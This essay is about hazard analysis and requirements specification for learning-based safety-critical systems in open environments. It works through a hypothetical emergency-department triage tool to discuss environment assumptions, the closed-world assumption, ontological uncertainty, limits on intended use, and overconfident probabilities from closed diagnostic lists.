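# Specifying unwanted behaviour: hazard analysis for learning-based systems in open environments

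## Hazards, requirements and systems that learn

Hazards are the states and circumstances through which a system could cause harm. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for them, their causes and their consequences. Engineers begin it before a system goes into use and continue it during use. Its results become requirements, which are statements of what should be true in the world once the system is in place. Jos van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* traces the structured methods to the years after the Second World War, when the growth of aviation and spaceflight and concern about nuclear power stations led developers to do more than learn from past failures.

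Traditional hazard analysis methods suit a system whose makers wrote out what it should do. In a learning-based system, at least one function comes from training on data rather than written rules. Such systems now read medical images and help drive cars, and they have to handle patients and traffic conditions that nobody described in advance.

One hypothetical example is a system in a hospital's emergency department. A patient arrives short of breath, a nurse writes notes and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. The software uses the notes and the image to rank a fixed list of possible causes, including pneumonia, heart failure, a collapsed lung and a blood clot in the lungs, and to mark the case urgent or routine. Its developers trained it on the records of past patients instead of writing rules for reading X-rays.

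### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual vocabulary for medical devices comes from the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a patient with a clot dies in the waiting room, the death is the harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case a routine mark on a patient who cannot safely wait. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes somebody to the hazard. The wrong mark creates one when a nurse reads it and sends the patient back to a chair, but not while a doctor is already treating the patient.

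Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose 10,000 breathless patients come to the department each year, 200 of them cannot safely wait, and the system marks 10 of those 200 as routine. If nurses notice nine of the ten errors in time, one patient a year comes to harm. The probability of harm is then 1 in 10,000 per patient, and the severity may be death. The hospital can lower that probability by reducing the number of wrong marks or by catching more of them in time.

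Engineers dispute the definition of hazard. Ladkin (1998) examined the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition, in which a hazard is a system state that leads inevitably to an accident under certain environmental conditions. A driver, by contrast, would call a child running into the road a hazard. Ladkin built a toy system of three objects in which about four fifths of the probability of loss came from paths that passed through no hazard state in Leveson's sense. Those paths are covered if a hazard is defined more loosely as a state or circumstance of the system that can lead to harm in some environmental conditions. Ladkin also recognised that the word may then cover every state from which an accident is possible. In a search meant to overlook as little as possible, it is better to include too many states than too few.

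### From hazards to requirements

The analysis of a medical device starts from its intended use, which covers the medical purpose, the patients, the users and the place. In the example, the patients are adults short of breath, the users are the nurses and doctors who read the output, and the place is one emergency department. Under the standard, the manufacturer must also consider misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as a nurse running a child's X-ray through the system on a crowded night.

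Analysts then look for hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one technique, in which analysts ask what might happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. The obvious hazard is an urgent patient marked as routine. Marking patients urgent by mistake is also harmful, because fifty people with colds at the head of the queue delay the one with a clot. A ranking with pneumonia at the top may stop a doctor from looking further.

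The manufacturer then assesses each risk against criteria it fixed beforehand. ISO requires these criteria to be objective but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Van Vroonhoven's sample chart plots five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, against four levels of severity, from minor to fatal. It classifies each combination as negligible, worth trying to reduce, or unacceptable. He warns that a chart alone does not amount to criteria, because regulations and other standards also affect what is acceptable.

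If a risk is too high, the designers try to eliminate the hazard or, if they cannot, to mitigate it. In the emergency department, they might add a hand-written rule that marks any patient whose blood oxygen reads below a fixed level as urgent, whatever the learned function outputs. Such measures can introduce new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which can itself fail. In the emergency department, an oxygen sensor on a cold finger can give a false reading. The standard therefore has a separate step for risks that arise from the measures. The manufacturer must then judge whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the measures, is acceptable.

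After several rounds of this, the analysts have a set of requirements and a description of the environment in which those requirements are meant to keep people safe. Validation means checking whether meeting the requirements would prevent the harm. Verification means checking whether the specification satisfies the requirements, whether the finished software satisfies the specification, and whether anything else in the software, such as an unused part of a library, could do damage. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. The difference arises because validation compares the written requirements with the real world.

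Once the system is in use, the manufacturer monitors it by collecting reports, reviewing them and acting on those that matter for safety. If a failure in service reveals a hazard or circumstance that nobody anticipated, the analysis starts again with it included. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists nearly the same steps in the same order, with design and certification added. It also states that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints.

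### Requirements, specifications and the world between them

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a statement about the environment, the part of the world where people will feel the system's effects. This is narrower than everyday use, which covers anything a customer asks for, including a delivery date. For the emergency department, a requirement is a statement about patients. A specification states what the system itself must do, in terms of its inputs and outputs. The software cannot move a patient or give a drug, and it interacts with the hospital only by receiving the image and notes and producing the ranking and mark. Everything between the mark and the patient's survival depends on how the hospital works. An environment assumption is a statement about the world that must be true for a system that meets its specification to also meet the requirement.

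A zoo turnstile shows how the pieces fit. In the case that Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked through, the zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The controlling computer cannot sense an entry. It registers coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Each visitor must push before entering, and the next cannot push until the first has entered, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Software that keeps the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes therefore ensures that

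entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

If visitors can climb over the barrier, the first inequality fails. The software still does everything in its specification, and the zoo loses money.

Pamela Zave and Jackson set out the general form in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). In the notation of Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, it reads

D, S ⊨ R.

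D stands for the assumptions about the environment (the domain), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊨ means entailment, so R is true in every possible situation where D and S are both true. Jackson, who writes E for D, stresses that R must follow without any further knowledge of the environment. D must therefore include any fact about the environment that the argument relies on.

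For the emergency department, assume for the moment that the developers wrote the rule for the urgent mark by hand, as a list of warning signs. Then one version of the three parts is this:

- R: every breathless patient whom a long wait would seriously harm sees a doctor within ten minutes of the X-ray.
- S: within one minute of receiving the image and notes, the system ranks the causes, and it gives the urgent mark if the image or the notes contain any of the warning signs.
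- D1: the image and notes reach the system at once, are accurate, and belong to the right patient.
- D2: every breathless patient whom a long wait would seriously harm has one of the causes on the list, and that cause produces at least one warning sign in the image or the notes.
- D3: staff bring every patient with an urgent mark to a doctor within nine minutes.

R follows from D1, D2, D3 and S. If waiting would harm a patient, there is a warning sign (D2), and it reaches the system (D1). The urgent mark then appears within a minute (S), and a doctor sees the patient within nine minutes more (D3).

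The argument fails at D2 for a breathless man with carbon monoxide poisoning, whose X-ray is clear and whose condition is not on the list. The system ranks only the listed causes and gives a routine mark, so he waits even though the system fully meets S. Jackson attributes such failures to errors in the requirements work, since the hardware and software may both perform correctly and the result still be disastrous. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

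D3 is fragile for a different reason. Jackson notes that a new system usually changes its surroundings, so D must describe the environment as it will be after installation. Software that marked every patient urgent would satisfy S but soon make D3 false, because no department has enough doctors to treat everyone as urgent.

There are also requirements that no software can meet because its inputs lack the necessary information. Jackson gives the example of a lift that should cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift can't do this because it has no way to identify who pressed which button. Similarly, a chest X-ray can look normal when the patient has a clot in the lungs. If the notes hold no clue either, the hospital has to change the environment, for instance by adding a blood test or a CT scan.

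### When examples replace rules

The hand-written list of warning signs was a simplification. A radiologist can recognise a collapsed lung, but nobody knows how to define one in terms of pixel brightness. The National Academies note the same difficulty with defining when an image contains a car. So the developers collected past X-rays and notes, labelled each with the cause that doctors eventually found and whether the patient could have waited, and trained a function to reproduce those labels. These examples replaced the written rules as the specification. They cannot cover every possible combination of inputs, and the National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete.

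The developers can still specify the learned function as a whole, but in a different form. The specification might state that, among 5,000 patients whose records were kept apart from training, the function marks as urgent at least 98 per cent of those who could not wait. A team can check this, but getting from it to R is harder. R can now cover only a proportion of patients. D must also include the assumption that next year's patients resemble the 5,000 in every respect that affects the function's output, and nobody can list those respects because nobody wrote the function.

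Bennaceur and colleagues argue that with learned systems, S is often underspecified and D is often implicit or only partly understood. They ran an automated braking system through simulated crossings, varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right, or in bad weather. If the assumptions stated in D allowed such a scene, it was a counterexample, because D and S held but R did not. Developers can respond by changing S, for example with more training data, by revising R, or by narrowing D. The team interpreted a failure in extreme fog as a case for narrowing D. The search covers only the kinds of variation built into the simulator, and the team does not claim that it finds every failure.

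Narrowing D helps less in a hospital than on a road. If D excludes fog, a driver can see when conditions fall outside it. The manufacturer of the diagnostic system can restrict its intended use to adults with one of the listed causes, but a nurse cannot tell which patients those are, because the system is meant to find the cause.

Standards bodies have so far kept the existing process. ISO confirmed standard 14971 as current in March 2025 and published a companion document with guidance on machine learning in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the document adds considerations specific to machine learning to the standard's clauses, but no new process or requirements. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it would apply to the emergency department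 system only if no such model processed the notes.

The difficulty with D predates learned systems. Jackson, writing about lifts and theatre bookings, held that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He proposed describing the environment in a few terms that people can recognise reliably, and accepting an approximation that is faithful enough. The approximation is good for a lift shaft because engineers chose the motor, the sensors and the doors, and little else gets in. An emergency department is an open environment, where relevant kinds of things will occur that nobody listed or could have listed. D is false for a patient who is one of the exceptions, so D, S ⊨ R does not guarantee that R holds for that patient. What can anyone require of a system when nobody can write D down completely?

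## What makes an environment open

In a closed environment, someone can list in advance every kind of object, event and interaction that matters to the system. People can then safely assume that anything not on the list is absent. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, which comes from work on databases. An emergency department is not a closed environment, because nobody can make a complete list for it.

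### When a blank means no

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, studied databases that answer questions by logical deduction. One of his examples is an airline's database, which has an entry for every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, he concludes that the flight does not connect them. Let DB stand for the contents of the database and P for a simple positive statement, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse". The rule is then

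if DB ⊬ P, conclude ¬P,

where DB ⊬ P means that P does not follow from DB, and ¬ means "not".

Without the closed-world assumption, a database that stores only positive facts can rarely answer "no". Reiter gives a table of four teachers and three students with four entries for who teaches whom. Two of the teachers have no entry for student B, but in ordinary logic it doesn't follow that they don't teach B, because the table might have gaps. Somebody could store the other eight pairings as explicit negatives, but in most domains the negatives far outnumber the positives. The closed-world assumption avoids that work, but Reiter notes that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. He thought that most applications met this condition.

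An airline can treat a flight missing from its timetable as nonexistent because a flight exists only once the airline schedules it. A drug allergy exists whether or not anybody has recorded it, so prescribing software that treats a blank allergy field as "no allergies" can be wrong. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared two record systems for 223 patients in Madrid who had medication allergies on file. Only the hospital's system listed an allergy for 94 patients, only the primary care system did for 36, and both did for 88. For the remaining five, the allergy appeared only in free-text notes. A doctor who checked only the primary care list would have found no allergy for 99 of the 223. One patient whose allergy was missing from the electronic record received amoxicillin without an alert and went into anaphylactic shock. Because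 the study included only patients with an allergy on file somewhere, it measures how often a blank hid a documented allergy, not what share of all blank fields are wrong.

Health records have a partial remedy for confusing "no" with "don't know". *Absent or Unknown Allergies*, a set of codes from the health-data standards organisation HL7, has one code for a patient with no known allergies and another for a patient with no allergy information. This works because somebody already knew that allergies matter and gave them a field, which nobody can do for a kind of fact that has not occurred to anyone.

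Partial knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose a patient took amoxicillin and ibuprofen on the same day and came out in a rash, and the doctor records that one of the two drugs caused it. Neither "amoxicillin caused it" nor "ibuprofen caused it" follows from the record, so the closed-world rule denies both, which contradicts what the doctor wrote. Reiter showed that the rule never causes such a contradiction in a consistent database that contains no either-or statements. These statements are common in medical notes but rare in timetables.

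Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption from the domain closure assumption, which holds that the only individuals that exist are those in the database. Machine learning usually combines the two. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes traditional methods as assuming that all the classes and the distribution of the data are known and fixed, both during training and afterwards. The emergency department system from the previous section makes this assumption when it ranks a fixed list of causes of breathlessness, so its ranking can be useful only if the patient's cause is on the list.

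### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Even someone who knows every object in a situation may be unable to list all the conditions under which an action will work. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, called this the qualification problem. He was trying to give a computer program common sense by writing it as logical sentences, including the rule that a person can use a rowboat to cross a river. The rule holds only if the boat has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Even if a programmer adds so many conditions that the rule is almost impossible to apply, somebody will still think of another.

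McCarthy illustrates the same difficulty with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy considers it cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve such puzzles without being told this.

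He proposed his own rule for jumping to conclusions, which he named circumscription. The program has a sentence stating that a boat will carry people across unless something prevents it. It then conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from its facts. If it later receives the fact that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when the set grows.

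The relation D, S ⊨ R is ordinary logic in this sense. D3, one of the environment assumptions in the hospital example, states that staff bring every patient with an urgent mark to a doctor within nine minutes. If a fire alarm empties the corridor, D3 is false and the argument for R loses a premise. The analysts could add "unless something prevents it" to D3, which would make it true, but it would no longer guarantee that any patient reaches a doctor. To restore the guarantee, they must suppose that nothing prevents staff from bringing patients to a doctor in time. McCarthy observes that this supposition works as a rule of inference in a river-crossing puzzle, where convention excludes everything unmentioned, but that someone crossing a real river should treat it as a hypothesis.

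### Large, random and changing environments

Size is one of several properties that make an environment hard to describe without making it open. A grey-scale image of a million pixels, with 256 levels for each pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. Nobody could list them all, but the previous sentence defines the whole set. The set of possible X-ray files is therefore closed, although no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of it. The set of conditions that can make the person being X-rayed breathless is open, because no comparable sentence generates all of them. A developer who has defined every input the software could receive may still have no complete list of what could cause those inputs.

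Randomness does not make an environment open. The next card from a shuffled pack is unpredictable, but it must be one of 52 known cards. Similarly, a hospital department may have a good estimate of how many patients with pneumonia will arrive in January without knowing who they will be.

An environment can also change in ways that its description already covers. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examines clinical prediction models across several hospitals. In February 2015, two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the investigators found no shift in the data as a result. At another hospital, they did find shifts when the numbers of two other blood tests changed, although the tests themselves were familiar. Changes like these can make a model much less accurate, but an analyst could have identified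 the relevant quantities beforehand and planned to monitor them.

Openness also differs from leaving the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to be used. A car designed for clear weather leaves its domain when it enters fog, but its designers knew about fog and explicitly excluded it. The National Academies point out that in an open world a system will also meet novel things inside its domain, such as new objects, vehicles and diseases. A system intended for adults short of breath was still within its intended use when the first patients with COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, though nobody could have listed the disease in 2018.

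Doctors have known about carbon monoxide poisoning for a long time, so the developers could have listed it. The case of the man in the previous section therefore shows only that their list was incomplete. COVID-19 is evidence for the stronger claim that no list made in advance would have been complete.

New combinations of familiar things also make an environment open. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has handled both lamps and glassware. Somebody asks it to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can follow a path that touches only the lamp and still pull the pitcher to the floor. A complete inventory of the objects in the house would not include this hazard, which arises because the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher.

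An environment's openness does not depend on whether the system learns from data. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, separate the uncertainty that comes from an open environment from the uncertainty specific to trained models. A car driven entirely by hand-written rules would meet situations its developers did not foresee, and a triage nurse using a printed checklist would meet cases it did not cover. With a learning-based system, somebody must also judge whether the training data represent an environment they can't fully describe.

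### Chance, missing knowledge and missing concepts

Engineers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that more observation could supply. A car's control system, for example, needs the wheel diameter to calculate speed. Just after the car starts, the system has only a rough estimate, which it improves by measuring as the car moves. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the source of this example, treats the distinction as useful but not crucial, because probability theory can express both kinds and combine them into one estimate of risk.

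Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system being modelled. They explain all three kinds of uncertainty with a universe that appears to contain just two planets. An observer who repeatedly records the planets' positions can state the probability of finding a planet in a given region, but under that model its position at any particular moment remains a matter of chance. The probabilities are also slightly wrong because the number of observations is limited, and this epistemic error shrinks as the observer makes more of them. Then the planets move in a way that neither the probabilities nor Newton's equations for two bodies predicted, because there is a third planet. The observer has to rebuild the model to include it, since measuring the first two planets more carefully would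 not have corrected the model.

In the emergency department, chance determines whether the next patient with a clot in the lungs has a normal X-ray. The hospital may be unsure how common such X-rays are, and it can reduce that uncertainty by reviewing more cases. Before 2020, its uncertainty about COVID-19 was ontological. The disease was not among the diagnoses it knew to consider, so counting pneumonias more accurately would not have reduced that uncertainty.

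Gansch and Adee admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, while ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct. They suggest surprise as a sign of ontological uncertainty. The classification also depends on whose model it is. Carbon monoxide poisoning was missing from the software's model of breathlessness, but the doctor down the corridor could have identified it immediately.

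Analysts can include unknown objects in an ordinary probability model by giving them a category of their own. Gansch and Adee do this for a camera that recognises cars and pedestrians. In their illustrative figures, an object the camera encounters is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something unknown with probability 0.1. The camera reports nothing for 4.5 per cent of the cars and pedestrians and for 70 per cent of the unknown objects. The probability that an object is known and missed is therefore about 0.04 (0.9 × 0.045), and the probability that it is unknown and missed is 0.07 (0.1 × 0.7). Most of the missed objects belong to the category the analysts know least about, and they could not obtain its probability of 0.1 by counting past cars and pedestrians.

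The extra category draws analysts' attention to the possibility. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could do more than that. Some of his critics had proposed dealing with the bridge and the sea monster by calling them improbable. He replied that people usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of such possibilities, so they have nothing to assign a probability to.

### Purpose, context and realisation

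Testing may not reveal whether concepts are missing from the analysts' picture of the world, as Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. They argue that nobody can completely express any of the three things that validation has to bring together: the system's purpose, the context in which it works, and its realisation, meaning what engineers build. They call these three the validation triangle.

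People cannot fully state a system's purpose because much of what they want from it is implicit. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the aimed purpose, which is what people want, from the intended purpose, which is what they write down. A doctor shown one patient could probably say what the software should do. But nobody can go through every possible patient, so the doctor writes a general rule, such as "mark patients who cannot safely wait as urgent". Another doctor may apply that rule differently to a dying patient who has refused treatment.

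An open environment has unlimited characteristics and interactions, and new ones appear after a system is released. Analysts have to select those they expect to matter, and the right selection depends on the system's design, even when the environment is the same. Metal structures beside a road matter to a car that uses radar because they reflect its signal. Heat radiation may not matter to that car, but it would if the designers added a thermal camera. In medicine, a metal necklace can spoil a chest X-ray but has no effect on a blood test.

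The realisation of a complex system cannot be fully described because the system's behaviour emerges from the way its parts interact. The system may not behave as its developers expect.

All reasoning about the system therefore uses a model, meaning any simplified representation, from a mental picture to a requirements document or a piece of code. This gives three versions of the triangle, which Poddey and colleagues label T̄ for the modelled version, T† for the actual one, and T̃ for the set of combinations that would carry no risk. Only an all-knowing observer could draw the exact boundary of T̃. With that boundary, validation would reduce to verification, because engineers could check the system against it as they check a program against its specification. The developers can inspect T̄ directly, but whether patients come to harm depends on how T† compares with T̃.

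Development turns a vague idea into a finished product through a series of steps. The authors call each step a deduction, a term they also use for generalising from examples. For the hospital system, the idea might be that no breathless patient should come to harm by waiting. Somebody turns this into a list of causes, somebody else labels old records with those causes, and a training procedure produces a function from the labelled records. Each result represents the one before it only under certain assumptions. If an assumption is false, there is a deductive gap between what people meant and what the product does.

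Each step also uses only the output of the one before it. If the list of causes leaves out carbon monoxide poisoning, the labels cannot include it, and the software would not learn it from a million more X-rays labelled in the same way. Poddey and colleagues conclude that the developers must go back at least to the step where the omission happened and redo the work from there. Gaps from the earliest steps therefore take the most effort to repair.

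A test can hide the gap because the people who design it often start from the same model. Suppose the hospital's team sets aside 5,000 old records, and in 40 of them the doctors' final diagnosis is not one of the listed causes. The team cannot score a ranking that doesn't contain the right answer, so it drops those 40. The software then finds 98 per cent of the urgent patients in the other 4,960 and passes. The arithmetic is correct, but the result supports the belief that the list is adequate only because the team excluded every patient who could have refuted it. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument. They consider it much worse than missing evidence, which leaves a team aware that it still has work to do.

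They then classify the possible relations between modelled, actual and acceptable behaviour. In the worst case, the system's actual behaviour is harmful and differs from the model, and nobody is monitoring the assumption that has failed. Tests derived from the model cannot reveal this case, so people discover it only when serious harm occurs, which the existing model can't explain.

The argument is conceptual, and Poddey and colleagues do not measure how often tests mislead in this way. There is some evidence that engineers leave the relevant assumptions unwritten. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. A guarantee proved about a model applies to the real machine only if the assumptions are true of that machine and its surroundings.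 Researchers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and they rarely stated those about neural networks. Li and colleagues excluded any assumption that no observation could contradict, such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which amounts to McCarthy's supposition about the boat.

### Closing an environment by narrowing its use

A manufacturer decides what its product is for, so it may argue that it can avoid these problems by restricting the intended use until everything that remains is on a list. Gansch and Adee recommend a version of this, which they call uncertainty prevention. They give it priority over other measures because uncertainty that never arises needs no further treatment.

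It works well in some places. An industrial robot can stand in a cell behind a fence, handling one type of part that arrives on a conveyor in a fixed position. If somebody opens the gate, a switch cuts the power. Similarly, a laboratory analyser that measures one substance in blood accepts one type of tube, and simple sensors can reject a tube that holds too little blood. When the laboratory changes the chemistry, as the two hospitals did with troponin, it chooses the date and can compare the old and new methods beforehand.

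These cases are manageable because people control what enters and can check the limits without relying on the function whose safety is in question. The gate switch, for example, does not have to recognise a human being. Neither environment is perfectly closed, since a blood sample may contain a substance that interferes with the reaction in a way no chemist has seen. But the remaining surprises are few, and a conventional analysis can cover much of what could go wrong. Poddey and colleagues acknowledge that the established standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars may be appropriate for systems that are not complex and work in a defined context.

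The emergency department has neither feature, and the first difficulty is how to word the limits. The manufacturer can exclude things by name, such as children, pregnant patients and known carbon monoxide poisoning. Staff can apply most of these exclusions, but the list covers only what somebody thought to name. Alternatively, the manufacturer can exclude "every patient whose illness is not on the list". Like "nothing can go wrong with the boat" in the puzzle, this wording covers everything, including diseases that do not exist yet, but staff cannot apply it to a patient who has no diagnosis.

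The software might apply the limit itself, using another learned function to detect patients who fall outside the intended use. The National Academies discuss such detectors for cars. A car restricted to motorways by day and in good weather can find its position by satellite, but it needs computer vision to recognise fog. Computer vision makes errors, so the detector will sometimes wrongly classify the car as inside its domain. To train a detector, developers must also collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain, and in an open environment nobody can list all of those either.

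In an invented example, 100 of the 10,000 breathless patients a year have a cause that is not on the list. A detector that flags 90 of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, sends 585 patients to a doctor without a ranking. It misses ten patients with unlisted causes, who each get a ranking made up entirely of wrong answers. The hospital could accept those figures if it knew them. But the figure of 90 assumes that next year's unlisted illnesses will closely resemble the ones used to test the detector, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check that assumption before the system goes into use.

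Narrowing can also fail while every patient remains within the written limits. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* follows software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients for whom the software raised alerts each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before each health system's first case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The number of alerts per day rose by 43 per cent, even though the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 per cent. The remaining patients were still hospital patients, for whom the software was meant, but they may have been sicker, so these counts do not show how many of the alerts were wrong. Staff still had more alerts to deal with, and *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, mentions in passing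 that a widely used sepsis system had to be switched off during the pandemic because it could not adapt to the changing patients.

A less dramatic change can do similar damage. The National Academies describe imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients are mainly military veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, so errors increase when cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second. This can happen even if every disease involved is familiar and the environment is not open. But the description "adults short of breath" fits the patients at both hospitals equally well. To exclude the second hospital, the manufacturer would have to know which differences between patients affect the software's output, and nobody could write down that part of D.

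## Diagnosis from a fixed list of diseases

The emergency department system gives each cause on its list a probability, and these add up to 100 per cent even when the patient's illness is missing from the list. A listed disease can then come out as very likely just because the others fit even worse.

### An example with Bayes's theorem

Suppose the list has only three causes. Among past breathless patients, 50 per cent had pneumonia, 30 per cent had heart failure and 20 per cent had asthma. These are the prior probabilities for a new patient before examination. The new patient has an unusual combination of findings, which occurs in 2 per cent of patients with pneumonia, 1 per cent of those with heart failure and 0.1 per cent of those with asthma. These are the likelihoods of the findings under each disease.

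Bayes's theorem combines the two sets of numbers. For a disease Hᵢ and findings E, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the sum of such products over the whole list:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ).

The product is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 for pneumonia, 0.003 for heart failure and 0.0002 for asthma. The sum is 0.0132, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.010 / 0.0132, or about 76 per cent.

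Suppose one breathless patient in a hundred has an infection that is not on the list, and 80 per cent of patients with this infection show the findings. If the developers add the infection to the list, each of the other three priors falls to 99 per cent of its old value.

| Cause | Likelihood | Prior, three causes | Result | Prior, four causes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.495 | 47.0% |
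| Heart failure | 0.01 | 0.3 | 22.7% | 0.297 | 14.1% |
| Asthma | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.198 | 0.9% |
| Unlisted infection | 0.8 | – | – | 0.01 | 38.0% |

The probability of pneumonia falls from 76 per cent to about 47 per cent, and that of the infection is about 38 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. A doctor who saw 76 per cent might reasonably start antibiotics without further tests, but another test is plainly worthwhile when the two probabilities are this close.

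The odds of pneumonia against heart failure are 10 to 3 in both calculations, because adding a disease never changes the ratio between two already on the list. A closed list can therefore rank its diseases correctly but give them probabilities that are far too high. This matters for the urgent mark, which depends on whether the probability of a dangerous illness is high enough to act on.

The sum of 0.0132 is a hint that something is missing, because it means that only about 13 in every 1,000 patients with a listed disease would show these findings. Dividing by the sum discards that information. If every likelihood were a hundred times smaller, pneumonia would still get 76 per cent. The developers could display the sum as a warning, but they would need to know how small it usually is when the disease is on the list, because a small sum can be normal. With twenty independent yes-or-no findings,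 each equally likely to go either way, any exact combination has about one chance in a million, even in a typical patient.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The developers could fix the example because they had a prior and a likelihood for the missing infection. They could find similar figures for carbon monoxide poisoning in medical records. They could also add an "other" entry and count how often past patients with unlisted diagnoses had the same findings. That would help with illnesses that resemble those earlier ones, but medical records can't provide figures for a disease that has not yet appeared.

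The philosopher Abner Shimony, in *Scientific Inference* (1970), used the name "catch-all hypothesis" for the statement that none of the specified hypotheses is true. Its likelihood is an average over everything it covers. If C is the catch-all and U₁, U₂ and so on are the unlisted diseases, then

P(E | C) = Σₖ P(Uₖ | C) P(E | Uₖ).

The hospital has neither a prior nor a likelihood for a disease that nobody has conceived. Suppose it guesses that the catch-all has a prior of 0.01. The catch-all's probability after the examination could then be anything from 0, if no unlisted disease produces these findings, to 43 per cent, if all of them always do. With a prior of 0.05, the upper limit would be 80 per cent. The hospital can still compare pneumonia with heart failure, but it has no basis for choosing a number between those limits.

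P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best of the theories they had thought of, and later scientists have then accepted a different theory that the old evidence supported equally well. He drew much of his evidence from nineteenth-century work on heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. A common reply is that science now has far more people and better methods, so it overlooks fewer alternatives. Whichever side is right about fundamental theories, diagnosis calls for caution because new diseases sometimes appear, as AIDS did in the early 1980s and SARS in 2002.

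### Outputs that must sum to one

A trained image classifier does not usually contain explicit priors and likelihoods. If it has to choose one label from a list, its last step is typically a function called softmax, which turns a score zᵢ for each disease into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax converts scores of 4, 2.8 and 0.1 into probabilities of about 76, 23 and 1.5 per cent. It gives the same probabilities for scores of −6, −7.2 and −9.9, because subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the result. Even if low scores mean that the image resembles none of the diseases, softmax removes that information, as the division in Bayes's theorem does.

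Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, discuss a new class of models that return a probability for each answer on a supplied list. They point out that when the right answer is absent, these models can give a high probability to a wrong one because it is the least implausible option. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, described the clinical consequence for learned systems more generally. Such a system may confidently keep making wrong predictions on inputs unlike its training data, and a busy doctor who has found it reliable may stop considering alternatives.

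Developers can avoid forcing the outputs to add up to a fixed total by giving each disease its own yes-or-no output, so that all the outputs can be low at once. However, the network was trained only on patients with familiar diseases, and this training does not ensure low outputs for a patient with an unfamiliar one.

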